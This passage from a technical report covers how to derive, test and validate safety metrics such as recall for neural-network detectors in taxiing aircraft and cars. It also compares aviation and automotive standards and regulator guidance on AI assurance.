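3. Work out how many images are available. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction takes 46 metres and braking takes about 20. The system must detect signs within 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The network processes 12 images in that time.
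4. Choose a rule for combining them. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses seven or more.
5. Calculate the tolerable miss rate. If each image has the same independent probability *p* of a miss, the probability of failure is

   Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12,

   where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and sets the limit at 0.1, so the network needs a recall of at least 90% in testing.
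6. Calculate the size of the test. The measured miss rate should be within 0.012 of the true one, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the data, requires 26,393 independent samples if the chance of a larger error is to be at most one in 1,000.

A recall of 90% per image can meet the limit because the network has 12 images in which to detect each sign, but this depends on how independent its misses are. If misses occur at the permitted 10% rate and are independent, the system would overlook a sign with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. If they are fully dependent, that probability would be 10%, 500 times the limit.

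Pai acknowledges that successive images from one camera are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements. Developers must verify the finished system with realistic, dependent data against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole sequence. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. He concludes that the derived values are the minimum required and that a network that meets them will also meet the safety limit.

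The demand for separate verification is sound, but the second argument fails. A network that misses the same 10% of signs in every image has the required recall and still exceeds the limit by a factor of 500. A recall of 90% is also not strictly necessary. If a network always misses a sign in the first five images, when it is far away, and always detects it in the last seven, its recall is only 58%, but the system never overlooks a sign. The threshold is a reasonable aim for developers who have no test sequences yet, but the evidence for safety has to come from those sequences.

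Pai's limit on the share of missed images in any sequence shows how easily a derived number can go wrong. The limit is 0.187, which permits two misses in 12. By the same binomial formula, a network with exactly the permitted 10% miss rate would have three or more misses in about 11% of sequences, although the system fails only at seven misses. Developers who enforced this limit on every sequence would reject a network that meets the other requirements.

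The choice of formula also affects the threshold. Dmitriev and colleagues required only five detections in 12 and used a Poisson distribution to derive a permitted miss rate of 19%. Under the binomial formula, the same requirement and miss rate would leave about 0.04% of signs undetected, twice the limit.

Pai's derivation also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. It leaves out false alarms and signs that the network confuses with others, and he notes that these omissions make the requirements too optimistic. He proposes dividing the tolerable miss rate between abnormal inputs and ordinary unseen ones, but has not yet worked out how. The method has not yet been validated.

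### Metrics and failure modes

Besides missing a sign, the aircraft's network can report one that is not there, which gives the pilots a needless warning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to link performance metrics to the safety assessment. In response, *AI Safety* (Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi, 2025) connects the metrics of a binary classifier directly to its failure modes and sets safety requirements for those metrics. The paper comes from the European Rotorcraft Forum in Venice in September 2025.

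Ranieri and colleagues start from the classifier's failure modes, whereas Pai works through a single mode down to the level of individual images. The approaches are complementary because each failure mode needs its own derivation. The car needs to brake for a person once in ten hours, but almost any of the 36,000 images it takes in an hour could make it brake when nobody is there. Suppose needless emergency braking is allowed at most once in 1,000 hours. If one detection is enough to trigger the brake, the false-positive rate per image must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

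Requiring two detections in three images would raise that limit to about one in 8,500 if false alarms are independent. They may not be, since a life-size poster of a person could cause one in every image. With a 5% miss rate and independent misses, the car would also fail to brake on 0.7% of demands instead of 0.0125%. Recall and specificity therefore need separate thresholds, and engineers have to choose them together with the rule for combining results across images.

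Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, extends the work to networks whose output is a number. This master's thesis, written in collaboration with Leonardo's helicopter division and co-supervised by Lecis and Ranieri, uses a network that predicts how far a helicopter will move in the next ten seconds of its approach to a runway. Its main metric is the exceedance rate:

exceedance rate = predictions with an error above *τ* / all predictions,

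where *τ* is the largest error the system can safely tolerate. If the worst effect of a misleading prediction is minor, the exceedance rate may be at most 10%, and if it is major, at most 5%. Developers must subtract a margin from both limits because networks usually do worse on new data. For the conditions in which the network performs worst, the limits are 15% and 7.5%.

These limits depend on severity. Dalla Corte justifies them as ambitious but achievable with current technology rather than deriving them from a failure rate. He stresses that they are not safety objectives on their own and that the system also needs protections such as monitors, fallback functions and human oversight. These protections may be enough in practice, but someone still has to show how many of the remaining errors they catch. If 10% of predictions are wrong and the system may act on a wrong prediction only once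 in every 10,000 predictions, the protections must stop 99.9% of the errors.

### Demands, conditions and harmful errors

An error in the demand rate causes a proportional error in the hazard rate. If the car needs its brake once an hour instead of once in ten hours, the network may fail on only 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the demands. If misses are independent, the required recall rises from 96.3% to 98.3%, because the network fails only when it misses in all three images. Dependent misses raise the requirement from 99.995% to 99.9995%, which allows only a tenth as many misses. Assuming independence therefore also makes a wrong demand rate look less serious than it is.

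The share of positive cases in a test set is no substitute for the real demand rate, because developers often include extra cases of the kind they want to test. Petty (2025) makes this point about a safety score that weights each correct and incorrect answer by its consequences. A score from one test set says nothing about how the classifier would score with a different share of positive cases. Petty's improved version takes the error rates from the test and the share of positives from an expert's estimate of operating conditions:

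score = weighted correct answers / (weighted correct answers + weighted errors).

If a miss has a weight of 20 and every other outcome a weight of 1, a detector with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate scores 66% when half the images contain a person and 98% when one in 100 does. An expert's guess at that proportion can change the score more than a real improvement in the network would. For a car, the developers could instead count demands in recorded driving, as long as they do not rely on the detector itself to find the people.

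Changing conditions also undermine the derivation because, as Pai notes, the miss rate may drift over time. He recommends that developers define the operational design domain carefully and consider how long the inputs will remain stable. This properly limits the claim, but it gives developers no way to tell when the stable period has ended.

The separate estimates by Herd and colleagues are a more practical answer, because the failure probability has to stay roughly constant only within each situation. They calculate an overall rate by weighting each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs. Suppose 5% of the car's demands occur on rainy nights, when the network fails on 7 in 10,000, and the rest occur in better conditions, when it fails on 1 in 100,000. The overall rate is 4.45 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, just within the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the share of rainy nights doubles in winter,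 the rate rises to 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ and exceeds the limit, although the network has not changed. Operators could predict this increase from weather records, without waiting for accidents.

The method needs enough data for every situation. In Dalla Corte's illustrative case, the exceedance rate is about 0.8% overall but 4.8% at night with visibility below one kilometre, a condition with only 96 samples. Five exceedances in 96 would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 12%, so the developers could not tell whether the network meets the 7.5% limit for major failures. Herd and colleagues observe that industry usually neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for a whole system. Safety arguments combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

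Finally, the errors that the metric counts must be the ones that lead to the hazard. Dalla Corte explicitly assumes that every error above *τ* causes a failure, since otherwise the exceedance rate would not equal the failure probability. Where no regulation or comparable conventional system provides a value for *τ*, he suggests dividing the largest deviation the system can tolerate by the factor by which the system amplifies the network's error. If a helicopter may be at most 30 metres off course and each metre of prediction error can push it 1.5 metres off, *τ* may be at most 20 metres.

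For the car, the matching errors are misses in the last images before braking would come too late. Recall measured on all images of pedestrians, most of them far away or on the pavement, could be higher or lower than recall on these last images. The car also does not always get three images before it must brake. If a person steps out from behind a van in one demand in ten and leaves time for only one image, the network fails on 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.000125 = 0.51% of demands, even if all its misses are independent. This is 41 times the original figure of 0.0125%, and almost all of it comes from the sudden encounters. Before setting a recall threshold, the developers therefore need to know how many images each kind of encounter allows.

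## How much testing certification would need

The safety target for the hypothetical car allows its network 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Before a certification body accepts the car, tests must show that the network stays within that limit. To replace some of these tests with a metric such as recall, the body also needs evidence that the metric predicts failures, which requires a different kind of study.

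### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same probability *p*, and the trials are independent. It then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this probability is 5% or less, testers who see no failure can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below *p*. The number of trials they need is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

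since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule works for rates, with hours or miles in place of trials.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand (the car's network) | 60,000 demands |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (the same limit per hour) | 600,000 hours |
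| 10⁻⁸ per hour (upper limit of SIL 4) | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (American drivers) | 275 million miles |

The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance, with no deaths and no software changes. Waymo's fleet had driven almost as far by June 2026, but with more than one version of its software.

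An annex to IEC 61508 applies the rule to every SIL. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table, which requires 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours for SIL 4. This is ten times the figure above because the annex uses the lower end of the SIL 4 range, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A system's true failure rate must be far below the limit for it to pass such a test reliably. If the rate equals the limit, the system has only a 5% chance of passing. At a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%, and a 95% chance requires a rate of about a sixtieth of the limit. Testers can allow for failures by planning a longer test from the start. Allowing one failure takes about 4.7/*p* trials in total, and allowing two takes about 6.3/*p*.

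The trials must also resemble real use. Since successive images are not independent, testers should count demands instead of images. On the road, a demand arises every ten hours on average, so 60,000 demands take 600,000 hours. If testers stage each demand on a track in ten minutes, they need 10,000 hours. But the staged encounters must include children, wheelchairs, rain and darkness in realistic proportions, because driving at the same dummy 60,000 times would be little better than doing it once.

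### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test the most critical aircraft computers. If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

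Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. Butler and Finelli keep the same target and assume that each test takes 0.1 seconds. A controller that processes ten inputs a second would then need 1.14 million years of testing, but a system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years because it has far fewer opportunities to fail during a flight. An emergency brake resembles the second system if testers can treat each demand as a separate event. But testers must also check whether each answer was right, which usually takes a human annotator for camera images.

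Butler and Finelli show why developers cannot instead establish extreme reliability by extrapolating from their progress in debugging. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

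*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

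The strict targets have a practical justification. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 aircraft will have such a failure within 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

Redundancy does not avoid the problem. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person about once in a million encounters. Confirming each detector's miss rate separately would take about 3,000 encounters, but confirming the rate at which both miss would take about three million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at this level. Daniels and Tudor cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed together on far more tests than independence would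 predict. Two networks trained on similar images could easily have the same weakness.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Assessors often know something about a system before the final tests, for example that its developers worked carefully. Conservative Bayesian inference takes such evidence into account. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. In the conservative version, assessors state only one or two beliefs and assume the least favourable distribution that fits them. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) cites several papers on combining development evidence with test results, including one by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues from 2011.

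Suppose a reactor's shut-down system may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. From its development, the assessors are 90% sure that it fails on at most one in 10,000. The least favourable distribution places this 90% at exactly one in 10,000. It places the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing the tests. After *n* demands without a failure, the probability that the system meets its limit is therefore at least

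0.9 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*).

This reaches 95% after about 830 demands, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. (The two percentages differ in meaning. The Bayesian one is the probability that this system is acceptable, while the rule of three limits how often an unacceptable system would pass.)

The reduction in testing depends on the prior belief. If the assessors are only 50% sure, they need about 3,270 demands, more than the rule of three requires. If they are 90% sure that the system meets the limit but have no view on whether it does better, failure-free tests never raise the guaranteed probability, because in the worst case the true rate is either exactly at the limit or just above it, and tests cannot distinguish the two. For a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour and 90% prior confidence that the rate is 10⁻⁹ or lower, the method still requires 83 million failure-free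 hours.

Prior evidence helps most when the software might have no faults at all. If assessors give a shut-down program a 90% chance of being perfect, then after 1,000 failure-free demands its chance of failing on the next one is at most about 4 in 100,000, whatever they assume about the other 10%. Proof and simple design can sometimes justify such a belief, but they can't for the car's network because its developers already know that it misses people. Any prior for the network would have to come from similar networks with long service records, and few such records are public.

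### Simulating rare events

Simulation provides many more demands than a test track, but most runs of ordinary driving contain nothing dangerous. Suppose a person steps out from behind a van in one drive in 10,000, and the car hits the person in 5% of those drives. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per drive, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no collisions. With importance sampling, testers simulate rare conditions more often than they occur and give those results less weight to compensate.

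If the testers instead include the person in half of the 10,000 runs, they will see about 250 collisions. Each of these runs counts as (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 0.0002 of an ordinary run, and the estimate is

250 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Ordinary simulation would take 50 million runs to produce as many collisions.

With 250 collisions, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 6%. Errors in the simulator can be far larger, and more runs do not reduce them. If people actually step out from behind vans in one drive in 2,000, and the car hits 20% of them because real pedestrians are harder to see than simulated ones, the true collision rate is 20 times the estimate. The simulation also omits hazards that its designers did not think of. In the TeraSim tests, the planner received perfect information, so no perception error could cause a crash.

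Checking the simulated collision rate directly would take as much real driving as the simulation was supposed to save. Testers can instead check the quantities it depends on, which involve events common enough to measure. Recorded traffic shows how often people step into the road, staged tests show how often the detector misses them, and track tests measure the braking distance. Testers also have to show that these quantities combine as the simulator assumes. If the simulator treats visibility and braking distance as independent, it will underestimate the danger of heavy rain, which makes both people harder to see and the road slippery.

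### What a model update does to the evidence

Daniels and Tudor list another condition for statistical claims about software, which is that any change restarts the count of hours unless someone can justify why the earlier data still apply. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, and the maker updates the network every 30 days. Each version then accumulates 300,000 hours. Even with no failures, this only supports a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. No version would reach the 600,000 hours required for the car's network.

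This condition is strict because there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do to reliability, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993. Engineers can see which lines changed in a conventional program, but retraining usually changes most of a network's parameters. An update meant to improve detection of wheelchair users could therefore make the network worse at detecting cyclists at night. The National Academies warn that small changes in training data, model parameters or the environment can have very large effects, and call for new methods of managing them.

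Some earlier evidence is still useful after an update. The developers can run the new network on recordings of the same 60,000 demands, which takes hours instead of years. The test is fair only if they have not trained the network on the recordings or used results from them to choose between versions. Recordings also cannot show how an encounter would have continued if the car had acted differently.

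The old version's test results can also count as prior evidence. If assessors are 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it, because in the worst case the doubts of 5% and 10% add up. Without new tests, ten such updates in a row would reduce this minimum confidence to zero.

### The dispute over software failure probabilities

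These calculations assume that software has a probability of failure, and standards differ on this. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evaluation of software, but DO-178C does not let developers derive a failure rate from the assurance level to which they built the software.

Daniels and Tudor criticise the usual model, the Bernoulli process, which treats each run as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. In one of their examples, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter on every run. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. In another, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts in March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also object to treating a million copies that each run for an hour as equivalent to one copy that runs for a million hours, because the one-hour runs provide no evidence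 that the program can run for two hours.

In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake, because a test has to cover the dates on which the program will run. They accept that the Bernoulli model is not always appropriate but consider it reasonable for a reactor's protection system, where a year may pass between demands. The protection software of the British reactor Sizewell B was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this limit.

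*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) gives the conditions for using the model. A trial must start from a known state, receive a defined trigger and end in either success or failure. Its outcome must not depend on earlier trials, and the probability of success must be the same in every trial. Resetting the memory before each trial therefore removes the counter problem. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers cannot simply look up the required hours in the IEC annex. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) had already called the annex sparse and sometimes misleading.

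Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on disciplined development and mathematical proof. They report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini reply that thirty years of good service is itself a statistical argument, and that Daniels and Tudor have not shown that following the standard produced the record. Certification must also cover accidents in which the requirements were wrong, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which this record leaves out.

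The evidence for proof tools is encouraging but not independent. In a trial with 48 errors planted in car software, a tool from Tudor's company, a competing tool and human reviewers each found all 48. The tool from Tudor's company also found an error that nobody had planted, and it was 60% to 80% faster than the alternatives.

Both sides accept that tests cannot demonstrate the most extreme targets before a system enters service. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Tudor agreed that the environment is random but denied that software has a reliability. Littlewood suggested "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair" instead, in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015). This wording describes what the tests measure and keeps everything certification needs.

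The case for statistical testing is strong when reliability targets are modest. In a later discussion on the same list, Martyn Thomas observed that about 200 days of testing could demonstrate a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours with 99% confidence, provided the test environment is realistic and the testers detect every failure. Bishop (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, added that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems.

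#### What changes with a neural network

Sovrano and Masetti note that researchers have hardly applied the large body of knowledge from this long dispute to AI. A network that evaluates one image at a time meets Ladkin's conditions more easily than many conventional programs do, because it starts every image from the same state. A tracker carries information from one image to the next, so testers should treat the whole encounter as one trial. A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same alarm message correctly once and wrongly the next time, so testers have to repeat each input as well as vary the inputs.

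The condition of a constant failure probability is harder to meet. Testers can apply it separately within each driving situation, as Herd and colleagues do. If the car's system estimates a 70% probability of rain, they count 0.7 of the observation as evidence about rain and 0.3 as evidence about dry weather. Treating situations separately is more realistic but takes more data. To demonstrate the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ separately in eight situations, testers need 480,000 failure-free demands instead of 60,000.

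Certification also has to rely more on statistical testing for a neural network than for conventional software. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what a person looks like in a camera image, so there are few requirements that the network could be proved to meet.

A network's errors are often frequent enough to measure. Lohn noted in 2020 that leading image classifiers failed more than once in 100 uses. He calculated that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail less than once in 1,000 hours, and argued that reliability is a more immediate problem for AI than testing. His calculation counts every misclassified image as a failure, which is too strict for a braking system that combines several images. But he is right that a few hundred tests are enough to reject a component that fails on 1% of demands when the limit is one in 20,000.

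### A study to validate a metric

A study to validate recall as a metric for pedestrian detectors could have six parts:

1. Repeat the measurement. Two laboratories measure the recall of the same detectors on separately collected images. If their results for one detector differ as much as the results for different detectors, recall is too unreliable to study further.
2. Plant known faults. The researchers damage copies of a detector, for example by removing wheelchair users from its training images, and make harmless changes to other copies. Recall should fall only for the damaged ones.
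3. Compare many detectors with hazardous outcomes. Each detector controls the same simulated car in a realistic mix of encounters, and the researchers count the failures to brake. They decide on the analysis beforehand and check whether recall predicts failures better than other available metrics do.
4. Predict results at unseen sites. The researchers fit the relation between recall and failures in some cities, then test it in other cities, in a second simulator and on detectors from other developers.
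5. Let developers optimise. Half of the development teams get a bonus for raising recall, and the rest work as usual. If the first group's detectors fail more often than other detectors with the same recall, the metric is unsafe as a target.
6. Follow the cars in service. Before each release, the maker publishes the failure rate that recall predicts. Later, it compares this with the failures that an independent sensor records on the road.

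#### How many models

The third part needs enough detectors to distinguish a real correlation from chance. For a true correlation *r*, the number that gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level is approximately

*n* = (2.8 / artanh *r*)² + 3, where artanh *r* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)].

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
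| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

A statistically significant result shows only that the correlation is unlikely to be zero. If 29 models have a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, which is too wide to justify a pass mark. To show that a correlation exceeds 0.5 when its true value is 0.7, researchers need about 81 models. The models must be independent designs, since ten versions of one network provide much less information than ten networks from different developers.

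Measurement errors raise the number further. The correlation that researchers can expect to measure is

true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the failure rate),

where reliability is the share of the variation between models that does not come from chance. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the expected measured correlation is only 0.38, and the number of models needed rises from 20 to 53.

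Each model must also fail often enough for the researchers to estimate its failure rate. An estimate based on 100 failures has a chance error of about 10%. A detector that fails on 1% of demands produces 100 failures in 10,000 simulated runs, but one at the car's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ needs two million runs. Testing 29 such detectors would take 58 million runs, unless importance sampling reduced the number. Poor detectors need fewer runs because they fail more often, but a correlation among them may disappear among detectors good enough to certify.

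Comparing software versions in service takes even longer. Suppose one version has a dangerous failure every 100,000 hours and another fails half as often. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 68 failures in total, or 4.5 million hours with each version. The fleet of 10,000 cars would have to keep each version for 450 days instead of 30. Researchers could count milder, more common events instead, but they would first have to show that these predict the serious ones.

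### Studies that come close

Several studies carried out one or two parts of this design.

| Study | Part it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | Compared detection metrics with simulated collisions for 16 detectors | Only eight designs, one simulator and one planner |
| Liao and colleagues | Compared a score with collisions and used a related measure as a training target | No independent test |
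| Guerin and colleagues | Evaluated a driving monitor by detector errors and by accidents | Only one monitor |
| Taori and colleagues | Tested 204 classifiers under synthetic and natural changes | No complete system |
| Dong and colleagues | Compared neuron coverage with robustness for 100 models | No complete system |
| Kopanitsa | Followed four clinical systems in routine use | No patient outcomes |

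By the formula above, a study of 16 independent detectors has an 80% chance of finding a correlation of about 0.65. Schreier and colleagues could therefore find the strong correlation between average precision and collisions, but would probably have missed a moderate one. A larger study would be expensive but would need no new methods. Service data are harder to get because only operators of large fleets have them.

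Certification bodies would benefit from a systematic count of the safety metrics that have passed such tests, but the catalogues by McCormack and Bendechache and by Awadid and colleagues do not provide one. The nearest equivalent is the count by Bean and colleagues of language-model benchmarks with evidence of construct validity, but having such evidence is a much weaker requirement than predicting hazardous failures.

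The National Academies report that academic papers, standards and engineering practice offer little on evaluating learned components after integration or in operation. They also want metrics for specific variables, scenarios and tasks. A useful count of validated metrics would therefore have to state what use researchers validated each one for, since recall might predict failures to brake in a city but not on a motorway.

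## What standards and regulators ask for

Standards bodies and regulators could require this kind of validation before a developer relies on a metric. Their documents can be compared by whether they name metrics, set values for them, and require evidence that the metrics are valid. Most leave the choice of metrics and values to the developer and address validity only indirectly.

### EASA's guidance for aviation

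EASA, the European aviation regulator, explains in *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* how to connect AI metrics to a safety assessment. The paper's second issue, from March 2024, is guidance rather than law and covers systems that assist humans or cooperate with them. Applicants choose their own metrics. But where the safety assessment needs numbers, the metrics should give a conservative estimate of how likely each kind of failure is. EASA suggests a procedure that amounts to the following:

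1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and list the ways it can fail.
2. Choose metrics for these failures and set provisional thresholds from the safety objectives.
3. Work out what failure probability each metric value implies.
4. Estimate how much worse the model may do on new data, and add a margin.
5. Calculate how later processing, such as combining several images, changes the failure probability.
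6. Find conditions in which errors are unusually common, and restrict or protect the system there.

Pai's derivation for the taxiing aircraft is similar. Suppose his sign detector misses the sign in 8% of 10,000 independent test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true miss rate is below 9.9% with 99.9% confidence, so it meets his limit of 10%. The margin of 1.9 percentage points is acceptable for the sign detector, but it is about 370 times the entire allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand for the hypothetical car's network. This method therefore suits error rates per image much better than rare system failures.

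EASA warns that such errors are averages, so a detector with a good error bound may still miss a particular sign every time. It acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation. Developers who duplicate a function have to check that the two components' errors are uncorrelated.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA also requires evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data in each. If each parameter is split into ten intervals, five parameters give 100,000 boxes and ten parameters give 10 billion. Developers can fill the boxes with data for a few sensor readings, but can hardly do so for everything that varies in a camera image.

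EASA's objectives for systems in service come closest to requiring predictive validity. Before approval, applicants have to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their design assumptions still hold. They should also collect data on incidents and near misses, which EASA expects them to use to update the original safety analysis. These records could show whether the failure rate predicted for one system was right, but somebody would have to compare records from different systems to find out whether the same metric works for others.

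Aviation grades components by development assurance level (DAL), from A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA initially excludes AI components at levels A and B, citing limited operational experience and a lack of accepted methods for the most critical uses. Aviation guidance generally allows about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour and 10⁻⁵ major ones, the severity associated with level C. By the rule of three, demonstrating 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 failure-free hours, and demonstrating 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion. The exclusion therefore mostly keeps AI out of components whose failure-rate targets testing cannot demonstrate.

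#### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Binding rules are still some way off. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). According to AVweb, the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

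The paper for the authorities describes AI assurance as including robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how their evidence links to that assessment and whether the model reaches "an appropriate level of performance", but it gives no figures for that level.

The third issue of the concept paper is also only a proposal. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate without a human present. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) matches several objectives of the second issue to renamed ones in the third, including the analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, so at least part of the earlier approach remains.

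mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports an addition that would let a system shown to make operations safer qualify for an assurance level one step lower, within firm limits. The 2024 issue allowed no such reduction for the parts of an AI component. If EASA adopts the idea, safety metrics would become more important. An applicant with a traffic detector, for example, would have to estimate how many collisions it prevents, and an inflated estimate could weaken the checks on the detector itself.

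### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap is a strategy and does not prescribe metrics or values. The FAA plans to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and to rely on industry standards where it can. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation and needs different assurance.

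SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are still developing the main industry standard jointly, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In its annual report for 2025, EUROCAE (2026) lists ED-324 as under development, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a target of December 2026. An earlier schedule had aimed for June, after the first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

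The existing software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace code back to requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains that this fails for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from trained numerical weights that no requirement specifies. The new standard, still in draft, is meant to fill that gap. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Developers may not use it for aircraft components above level C. For air traffic systems, the draft includes levels that EASA's 2024 guidance does not yet accept.

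The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, a detector that misses 8% of images is correct if its requirement permits 10%. Whether the detector is safe enough to use then depends largely on how the developers derived the 10%.

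### Road vehicles and functional safety

Standards for cars likewise let developers choose the numerical targets. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a person in glare. Developers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum collision rate, and derive a validation target from it, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event. They must justify both, so the standard does require them to reason about how test results relate to harm.

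ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach and ISO 26262 to AI components. Developers derive requirements for the component from those for the vehicle, then use evidence to argue that the component meets them. The American standard UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, along with safety performance indicators.

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions but no metrics for the AI inside them. The 2010 edition was still in force at the end of 2024, and committees were still working on the next one. Sovrano and Masetti had expected in 2022 that the standard would be harmonised with European AI law or replaced by 2024, but neither happened.

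ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first class with existing safety standards and the second with additional measures, but no adequate method is known for the third. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to set requirements on the same subject.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods such as those in the verification competitions. A developer can follow Part 2 to prove that a network's output is stable for a stated range of inputs, but it is up to the developer to choose a range that matters for safety.

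The table compares the published documents and leaves out drafts.

| Document | Names metrics? | Sets values? | Requires evidence of validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | No, applicants choose | No | Partly, through failure estimates and service data |
| FAA roadmap | No | No | No |
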